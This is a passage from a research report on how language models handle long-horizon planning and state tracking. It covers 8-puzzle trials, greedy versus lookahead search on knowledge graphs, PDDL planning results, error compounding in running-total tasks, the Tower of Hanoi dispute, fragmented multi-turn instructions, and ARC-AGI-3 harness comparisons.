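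A model that writes the whole list has to find one solution, but one that starts over on each turn has to find a good continuation about twenty times in a row. If it chose well on 95% of turns, it would get through 22 turns without a mistake in only about a third of trials.

The rule against loops made mistakes more damaging, since a model that took back a bad move would end the trial. A model could avoid longer loops only by luck, because the shortest way back to an earlier board without directly reversing a move takes 12 moves. A model given only its last move has no record of the board 12 moves earlier.

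The instructions also encouraged short-sighted play, because the model had to pick the move that makes "the most progress toward the goal" and reply with a single number. A common measure of progress adds up how many squares each tile is from its place, which gives 14 for the board above. Every move changes this total by exactly one, so a 22-move solution must contain 18 moves that reduce it and 4 that increase it, and a player who only makes moves that reduce the total can't solve the puzzle.

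This measure can be misleading. In the earlier test with feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's first seven moves on the same board cut the total from 14 to 9, but reduced the shortest remaining solution only from 22 moves to 21.

Lost memory doesn't explain every loop, though. In one trial, Llama slid tile 1 into the blank and slid it back on the next call, although the prompt showed its previous move. The paper describes models that "repeat moves", which suggests this was common. But the instruction against undoing moves was poorly worded. It was part of a sentence about equally good moves, "you may choose any of them but do not undo the previous move", so a model could take it to apply only to ties.

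The zero should be compared with the result for the rules-only prompt, which this test's instructions resembled, rather than with 30%. With that prompt, the four models together had solved about nine puzzles in 200 attempts. A fall from nine to none is unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than a fall from 30%. It is also hard to explain on Schepanowski and Ling's preferred reading, because supplying the board and the legal moves can't have made planning harder. The loss of the plan and of the visited boards can explain it.

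The test therefore removed one memory burden but added another. A better version would give the model the board at each move, along with its own plan and a list of the boards it had visited. Researchers have made a related comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, by running agents with and without access to their earlier reasoning.

The result also applies only to models that can't run code. A short program can search all 181,440 solvable boards in moments. Schepanowski and Ling excluded code because, with a search program, they couldn't have told whether the model itself could plan. That makes sense for their question, but an agent with a computer would not normally have to solve the puzzle in words.

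### Greedy choices on a supplied map

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such short-sighted choices. They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, which scores the available actions at each step and takes the highest-scoring one. An agent that follows this policy fails when the best first step looks unpromising.

The test used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. To answer "In which city was the author of this novel born?", the agent starts at the novel and has to follow the link "author" to a person and then "place of birth" to a city. The novel also has a link called "city of publication", which resembles the question more closely but leads to the wrong city and goes no further.

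Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. Then they changed only the rule for choosing links:

- The greedy agent follows the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extends all of them.
- Lookahead simulates two steps for each available link, using the real graph, and picks the link whose simulated path scores best.

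Greedy choice and beam search became much less accurate as the required path grew longer, while the accuracy of lookahead fell more slowly. Wang and colleagues also identified traps, which are first steps that score well locally but lose the path to the answer or make it much longer. The greedy agent took the trap 56% of the time, beam search 72%, and lookahead 24%.

Another test controlled every agent's first step to check that this step was responsible for the differences between the methods. The differences disappeared when the agents had to begin with a correct step, and all of the agents failed when they had to begin with a trap.

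The second half of this intervention proves little, because many traps are by definition steps after which the answer can no longer be reached. The first half is more informative, but the tasks are long only compared with single-step ones. Questions in one of the datasets need one or two links, and those in another typically need two to four, so a correct first step is a large part of the solution.

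Three propositions support the experiments, and the example of the novel shows how their proofs work. If "city of publication" scores 0.9 and "author" scores 0.6, the greedy agent picks the publisher's city and gets no reward, although a correct answer was two steps away. The reward for that answer could be any size, so the greedy agent's loss has no upper limit (Proposition 3.1).

Proposition 3.2 extends the argument to beam search. Suppose the novel has nine editions, each with a "city of publication" link that scores 0.9. A beam of eight fills up with these links and discards the "author" link before the agent learns where it leads. A wider beam doesn't help in general, because one can always add more editions.

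Looking one step further can be enough (Proposition 3.3). An agent that simulates what comes after each link finds that "author" leads to a place of birth and that the publishers' cities lead nowhere. It then chooses correctly if it can recognise a good answer.

The proofs are sound, but they depend on scores that carry no information about the future. If a model infers from the question that it needs the author first and scores that link higher, the greedy choice is correct. A greedy agent with perfect estimates of long-term value is optimal. The propositions therefore can't show that a language model's choices are short-sighted. The evidence for that is the measured rate of falling into traps, which applies only to the models tested.

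Lookahead has the same weakness at a greater distance. Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that if an agent looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps, an adversary can place rewards just out of its sight so that it loses at least

*R*max × ⌊(*H* − 1) ÷ (*k* + 1)⌋

where *R*max is the largest reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task could miss five such rewards.

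Their own method, FLARE, adds a fuller search. At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight actions. FLARE then simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps deep. Within a simulation, it follows the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + 1.4 × √[ log *N*(*s*) ÷ (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1) ]

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that took action *a* from state *s*, and *N* is the number of visits. The second term favours actions that FLARE has rarely tried. The language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and FLARE uses the score to update *Q* for every step on the path. FLARE then carries out only the best first action and searches again from the new state, so that a poor estimate does less damage.

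| | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, CWQ** | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| **Correct answers, WebQSP** | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| **Correct answers, GrailQA** | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| **Took a trap at the first step** | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| **Recovered after a first error** | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The first three rows are averages over four models and two agent frameworks on three sets of questions. In one framework, the small Llama model with FLARE scored 73.9% on CWQ, while the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice scored 68.6%. In the other framework, both scored about 58%. Since the graph was complete and the models were the same, better search must account for most of the gain within each model.

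Memory also helped somewhat. FLARE stores the scores of paths it has evaluated and reuses them for similar ones. Without this store, it reached nearly the same accuracy but processed about 60% more text. When Wang and colleagues held the amount of text constant, removing the store lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Whether reasoning models are greedy

The experiments behind the diagnosis of greedy failure used Llama 3.1 8B by default, the same small model that solved no 8-puzzles. The other models in the graph experiments were a larger Llama, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. None of these belongs to the generation of models that reason at length before answering. In the greedy condition, the harness also took the highest-scoring link at every step, so the results don't show what a model would do if it could study the whole graph first.

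In the 8-puzzle transcripts, by contrast, the models' behavior fits this report's definition of search better than its definition of a greedy policy. GPT-5-Thinking compared moves by their estimated distance to the goal, followed one branch until it stalled, and returned to an earlier board to try another tile. Its prompt had demonstrated this kind of search, but Gemini, whose prompt contained only ordinary worked examples, also abandoned several lines and started again. Both models searched badly, recording boards incorrectly along the way and including illegal moves in their final answers.

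Another result from Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, while an agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting completed 77.4%. On 200 tasks, that is a difference of less than one task. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, conceding that training can build some planning into the reasoning itself.

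Their account therefore best describes an agent that chooses one step at a time and can do little reasoning before each. The 8-puzzle test with the board supplied created roughly those conditions by asking for one number per call. Tests that require a complete plan are more informative about models that can reason for thousands of words.

### Whole plans in a formal language

Researchers in automated planning write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file lists the possible actions and what each requires and changes. In a delivery problem, for instance, a truck can drive between two cities only if a road connects them, and afterwards it is in the second city. A task file lists the trucks, the cities, the starting state and the goal. Together, the two files give the model an exact record of the world and an exact world model.

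For years, language models did badly on even tiny versions of such problems. PlanBench, the usual test, contains block-stacking tasks that have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Many researchers suspected that models succeeded only by recalling familiar examples, so they replaced the names of objects and actions with unfamiliar ones. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model produced no valid plans for block-stacking tasks renamed in this way. It tended to ignore the new names and use the original actions.

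In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 360 new tasks using eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, they gave conventional planning programs up to 30 minutes per task. These included LAMA, a standard baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

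| Tasks solved out of 360 | Standard names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| **LAMA** | 204 | 204 |
| **Scorpion Maidu** | 234 | 234 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 20 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 157 | 93 |
| **GPT-5** | 205 | 152 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 233 | 203 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on standard names but solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision of the paper, beat both planning programs on standard names and solved only 14 fewer tasks with random ones. Several of the models' plans were longer than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 ran to 1,729. A model can't write a valid plan that long without some reliable way to track the state.

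Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the disguise, so its training may have helped there. But in the four domains that it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with standard names, the same net loss as in the recognised domains, so recall of familiar problems can't explain much of its performance.

The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. In two of the eight domains, making sandwiches for children with allergies and collecting spanners to tighten nuts, the agent can repeat a simple routine. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 tasks in these two, and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 of 270 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved fewer of those 270 tasks than Scorpion Maidu, 156 compared with 181.

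Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where actions repeat. Even in block stacking, Gemini often used a general method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Sokoban offers fewer shortcuts, because the player can push boxes but can't pull them back. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while LAMA solved 21. The two models' one-third success rate is close to GPT-5-Thinking's 30% on the 8-puzzle. A floor-painting domain is an exception to the pattern, with Gemini solving 25 tasks and the best planning program 21.

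These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems with complete and exact descriptions. But the models plan inefficiently. They need clusters of specialised chips, whereas conventional programs typically finish within seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, and they say conventional programs remain well ahead at finding the shortest one.

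### Listing what is possible

A planner needs to find only one sequence of actions that reaches the goal, but some decisions depend on all possible sequences. For example, before the billing agent deletes the old tables, it should know whether any sequence of actions would restore them afterward. To conclude that none would, it has to rule out every sequence.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true, or what must happen in every successful plan.

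To find out whether the questions draw on one ability or several, Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers. The version they prefer has two abilities, and the probability of a correct answer is

σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

where each *θ* is one of the language model's abilities, each *b* is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. This version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a version with a single ability. The improvement is small, so the case for two abilities depends more on how they respond to changes.

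Larger models and longer reasoning helped with judging single steps but hardly helped with working out what is reachable. In a further test, a 27-billion-parameter model answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly by reasoning alone. It scored 70.0% when Huang and colleagues gave it a complete list of what could be reached, but it did worse with an incomplete list than with no list.

When the same model had to write a program to list the reachable states, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the rules incorrectly or listed the states wrongly. Whenever the program listed the right states, the answer was also right. A search program can therefore replace a model's own search, but only if the model can describe the problem to it accurately.

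Huang and colleagues also tested whether better records would help. They gave the models a harness with files for the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers, the sort of record that the 8-puzzle players lacked. Seven of the eight models that could use the harness were no more accurate overall with it than with ordinary reasoning.

Notes in the style of Reflexion, a method in which a model writes down lessons from failed attempts and tries again, did better. With them, the 27-billion-parameter model improved from 56.9% to 63.1% on reachability and from 53.8% to 65.4% on the facts that every plan must pass through. Huang and colleagues present such notes as an aid mainly to judging single steps, but the gain on these facts was the largest they report for any kind of question in this comparison. The complete list of reachable states gave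 no improvement on that kind of question. The two abilities may be less separate than their statistical model implies.

They acknowledge that larger proprietary models might behave differently, and the PDDL results make that plausible. The files may have failed because the models searched badly, but the models also had to maintain the files themselves, and after several rounds of bookkeeping they often produced incomplete lists of actions or wrong facts. Some may have searched sensibly from a record that was already wrong.

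## Tests that give the model the plan and leave it to keep track

Experimenters can also reverse the 8-puzzle design to rule out bad planning as a cause of failure. They tell the model which action *a* to take at every step and supply all the facts it needs, so it only has to apply the known *f* correctly and carry the new state *s* forward.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues built such a test from simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the experimenter sends one or more of the words, and the model adds their values to a running total. If the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct reply is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, it is −39.

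The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. The whole conversation, including the model's earlier totals, stays in the context. If the model gets one word per turn, it only has to find its last total and add one number.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes *H* steps without error with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

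*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| **99%** | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| **99.9%** | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| **99.99%** | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

When accuracy is high, the task length a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long. A test of single steps would show only a small improvement, such as from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

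The formula can be wrong when its assumptions don't hold. An agent that tests its work and fixes mistakes can finish a long job despite many errors. The error rate may also change during a run, for example as the context fills up, or some runs may be harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half of its runs and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 95%. The formula then predicts that success will fall to 50% after about 14 steps, but the perfect runs would keep it above 50% however long the task.

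A falling success curve is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Success falls to 50% at step 69 if the error rate is a steady 1%, but also if the rate starts near zero and climbs to 2% by that step, as it might if the model were gradually losing track. Halfway there, success would be 71% with the steady rate and 84% with the rising one, a difference that is hard to detect in a few dozen runs.

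Researchers can instead measure the chance of an error at each step among runs that haven't yet had one. If this chance rises, they still have to find out whether the model is forgetting, the context is too long or later steps are harder.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, telling them to reply without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. That is an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

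The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns. But their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a supplied number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of them contained errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, which suggests that context length was partly responsible. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect in this condition. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

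Self-conditioning can't explain when the first mistake happens, because it only makes a run worse after a mistake has been made. Sinha and colleagues also looked for it in annotated agent failures on three realistic benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. That evidence is weaker, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it has no better plan.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, in thinking mode, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model that ignores its previous totals has to add up the values again from the beginning, which it can do only while the earlier words remain in the context. If compaction kept only a wrong total, the model couldn't correct it.

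Deleting history helped models that didn't reason. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. The task requires only the latest total from earlier turns, so deleting the rest removed some of the model's past mistakes and nothing it needed. This wouldn't work for the billing agent, because its rule about sent invoices dates from Monday and would fall outside a short window.

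Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps within a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps. These scores date from September 2025, and several newer generations of models have appeared since.

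Newer models still appear to have trouble with longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds where each mechanical event has to set off the next. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was smallest when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. But worlds with more stages may also be harder to design, so these results don't measure execution alone, as the running total does.

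### Keeping a counter correct

Restating the current state at every step can prevent some of these failures. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and copy some text. If the record's code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of doing the sum.

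In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong. The chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model was no worse late in the run at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, so the rise may not be simple forgetting. The later errors were on codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps before, and on new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. Serval notes that the design can't separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes seen.

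The counter went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. A list of the codes already seen cut duplicate errors by about three quarters on one of the two test machines, but it also broke the counter in every run. A harness that adds a useful reminder may therefore disrupt something else the model is tracking.

Next, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a program supplied the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

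Such reminders also protected the counter from irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with reminders of the correct count. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never recovered, and 4 of the 8 that recovered for at least five steps later made errors again.

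An ordinary program can maintain a count perfectly, so a harness could supply this kind of state. It would have more trouble tracking the billing agent's unfinished diagnosis, because no simple program can determine which causes the agent has really ruled out. Serval also tested only small models without reasoning, on one artificial task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recursive method solves it. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

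In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. When the researchers put the recursive method in the prompt, the models still failed at roughly the same size. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning models have trouble with following logical steps as well as with finding a solution.

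A steady rate of small errors could also produce a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This is what would happen to a model that got 99.5% of moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a faultless solution |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 31 | 86% |
| **6** | 63 | 73% |
| **7** | 127 | 53% |
| **8** | 255 | 28% |
| **9** | 511 | 8% |
| **10** | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain this, because the first mistake should then come after about as many moves with twelve disks as with ten.

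Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply whose writing is credited mostly to the model Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to write out solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below that size, but argues that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

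Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of the paper by removing puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early would leave an answer incomplete but wouldn't cause an illegal move at that point, so output limits can't explain these failures.

Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The original experiments included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. No one had given the models a plan for this puzzle, so those failures are weak evidence of how well they can execute one.

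Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This suggests that the models already knew the method and that a computer could carry it out for them. It would also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help.

In case models already knew the Tower of Hanoi method, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle, and again found that supplying the procedure didn't help. But the Checker Jumping procedure tries legal moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it still has to search. Only the Tower of Hanoi result tests whether models can execute a known solution.

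### Instructions given whole or in pieces

A user often explains a job over several messages, and the model has to combine them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared three ways of giving the same instruction:

- The model receives the original instruction in one message.
- The model receives it as a list of short pieces, all in one message.
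- A simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, and the model can reply after each.

In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that has already answered "three hours" must change its answer to five.

Across six kinds of task, the 15 models kept 95% of their original score on average when given all the pieces in one message, so the rewording did little harm. Revealing the pieces over several turns reduced scores by 39% on average. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Their best attempts became only 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

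The earlier messages remained in the context, so the models hadn't lost any information. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too soon, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. They also tested two kinds of reminder on four of the tasks:

| Average score out of 100 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Original instruction** | 86.8 | 93.0 |
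| **Pieces joined in one message** | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| **One piece per turn** | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| **All pieces repeated at the end** | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| **Earlier pieces repeated every turn** | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the message that repeats all the pieces at the end than with the joined pieces, although both contain the same information. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers. A complete and recent record of the instruction was not enough to cancel the influence of those answers.

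Reasoning had solved self-conditioning, but it didn't solve this problem. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. They also wrote longer replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

These scores are from early-2025 models, but researchers have since found the effect in other models. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), accuracy on maths problems fell by at least 31% when the instructions came in pieces. Further training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. The effect may be much smaller in other kinds of work. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on factual questions and found that, without a retrieval system, spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by only 1.5 points compared with joining them in one turn.

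Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, report losses of up to 65%. Training a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the growing conversation reduced the loss considerably. The memory-trained models also outperformed models trained with the full history, even when both could see the full history during the test, so the memory training had improved how models combined information as well as what they kept. Both training studies used models that the researchers could retrain, so they don't establish how large the effect is in the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

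## ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 gives an agent neither the rules, as the 8-puzzle did, nor a plan, as the running total did. It is a set of 135 small video games without instructions, so the agent has to find out by playing what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. It must work out the rules and remember them from one move to the next, so the games test world modelling and memory together. In 2026, ARC-AGI-3's designers and OpenAI disagreed publicly about which of the two caused the low scores.

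### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, makes the games and tests models on them. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between its actions, so it has time to think. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing video games.

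Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that works out a game's rules by writing them as a program. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private. It tests commercial models on 55 of them, called the semi-private set, and uses the rest for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before.

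The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful person cleared a level in *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the agent earns

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%. The harness stops an agent that reaches five times the human count, and because players have to clear the levels in order, it never sees the later ones. Those count for more. In a six-level game, the first level contributes about 5% of the score and the last about 29%.

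Forgetting can sharply lower an agent's score under this formula. Suppose a person needs 20 actions on a level, 8 to discover how a lever works and 12 to use it. An agent that has to rediscover the lever five more times takes 60 actions and scores 11%. But an agent that remembers the lever and wastes 40 actions on a bad plan also scores 11%. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how the agent played.

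### What ARC Prize found in the replays

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it was released in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, coding agents compared the models' recorded reasoning with those strategies, and a person checked the findings.

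ARC Prize called the most common failure "true local effect, false world model". The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how that effect could help them win. In a game called cd82, for instance, the player has to copy a target pattern by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never worked out how to combine the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

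The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as if it were Breakout. Sometimes a model cleared a level with a wrong account of how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept clicking in the second level, which required it to match shapes and push them.

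The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a mistaken theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then abandoned it. In the game ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept questioning what kind of game it was playing, considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn.

ARC Prize concluded that the models could observe but couldn't fit their observations into a world model. The evidence for GPT-5.5 was less direct because it didn't return its private reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize had to run it again in a separate mode, with instructions to describe its thinking more fully, so its diagnosis and its score came from different runs.

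A model may keep dropping the right idea because it is bad at building world models, or because its reasoning from one turn isn't available on the next.

### OpenAI's two settings

Scores had risen by July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official harness had been limiting its model's performance.

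OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two ways Sol was losing information. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid written out cell by cell takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about 40 grids at most. A win as short as Opus 4.7's 37 actions in ka59 would nearly fill it.

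OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its own products. The new harness retained the private reasoning and, when the history grew too long, compacted it instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol cleared all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

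The reduction in text helps explain the improvement. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out the rules again from the grids before every action. The 8-puzzle players who received a fresh board on each call were in a similar position, but they had the rules. With its reasoning retained, Sol thought for less time per action and followed a more consistent strategy.

OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, so its experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Part of the gain may also have come from how OpenAI trains its models. Their private reasoning stays in the conversation during training, so they haven't practised working without it. A model trained to rely on short visible notes might have lost less when that reasoning was removed.

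The official harness did allow a model to leave itself notes. Its original instructions asked for an exact action and added, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but didn't suggest using the reply for notes. ARC Prize rewrote the instructions to invite notes in June, when it tested Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize would not retest the six earlier models, because this would cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 therefore played with less encouragement to keep notes than later models.

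This evidence weakens the diagnosis from May but doesn't overturn it. Lost reasoning could easily explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions. It explains Opus 4.7's failure in ka59 less well, because the wrong theory persisted from one level to the next. Dropped history also can't explain the failure in cd82, where both effects appeared within the model's first six actions. OpenAI reported its comparison only for Sol, so it doesn't show how many of the May failures better memory would have prevented.

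Chollet accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies made comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

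### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

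| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| **Low** | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| **High** | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

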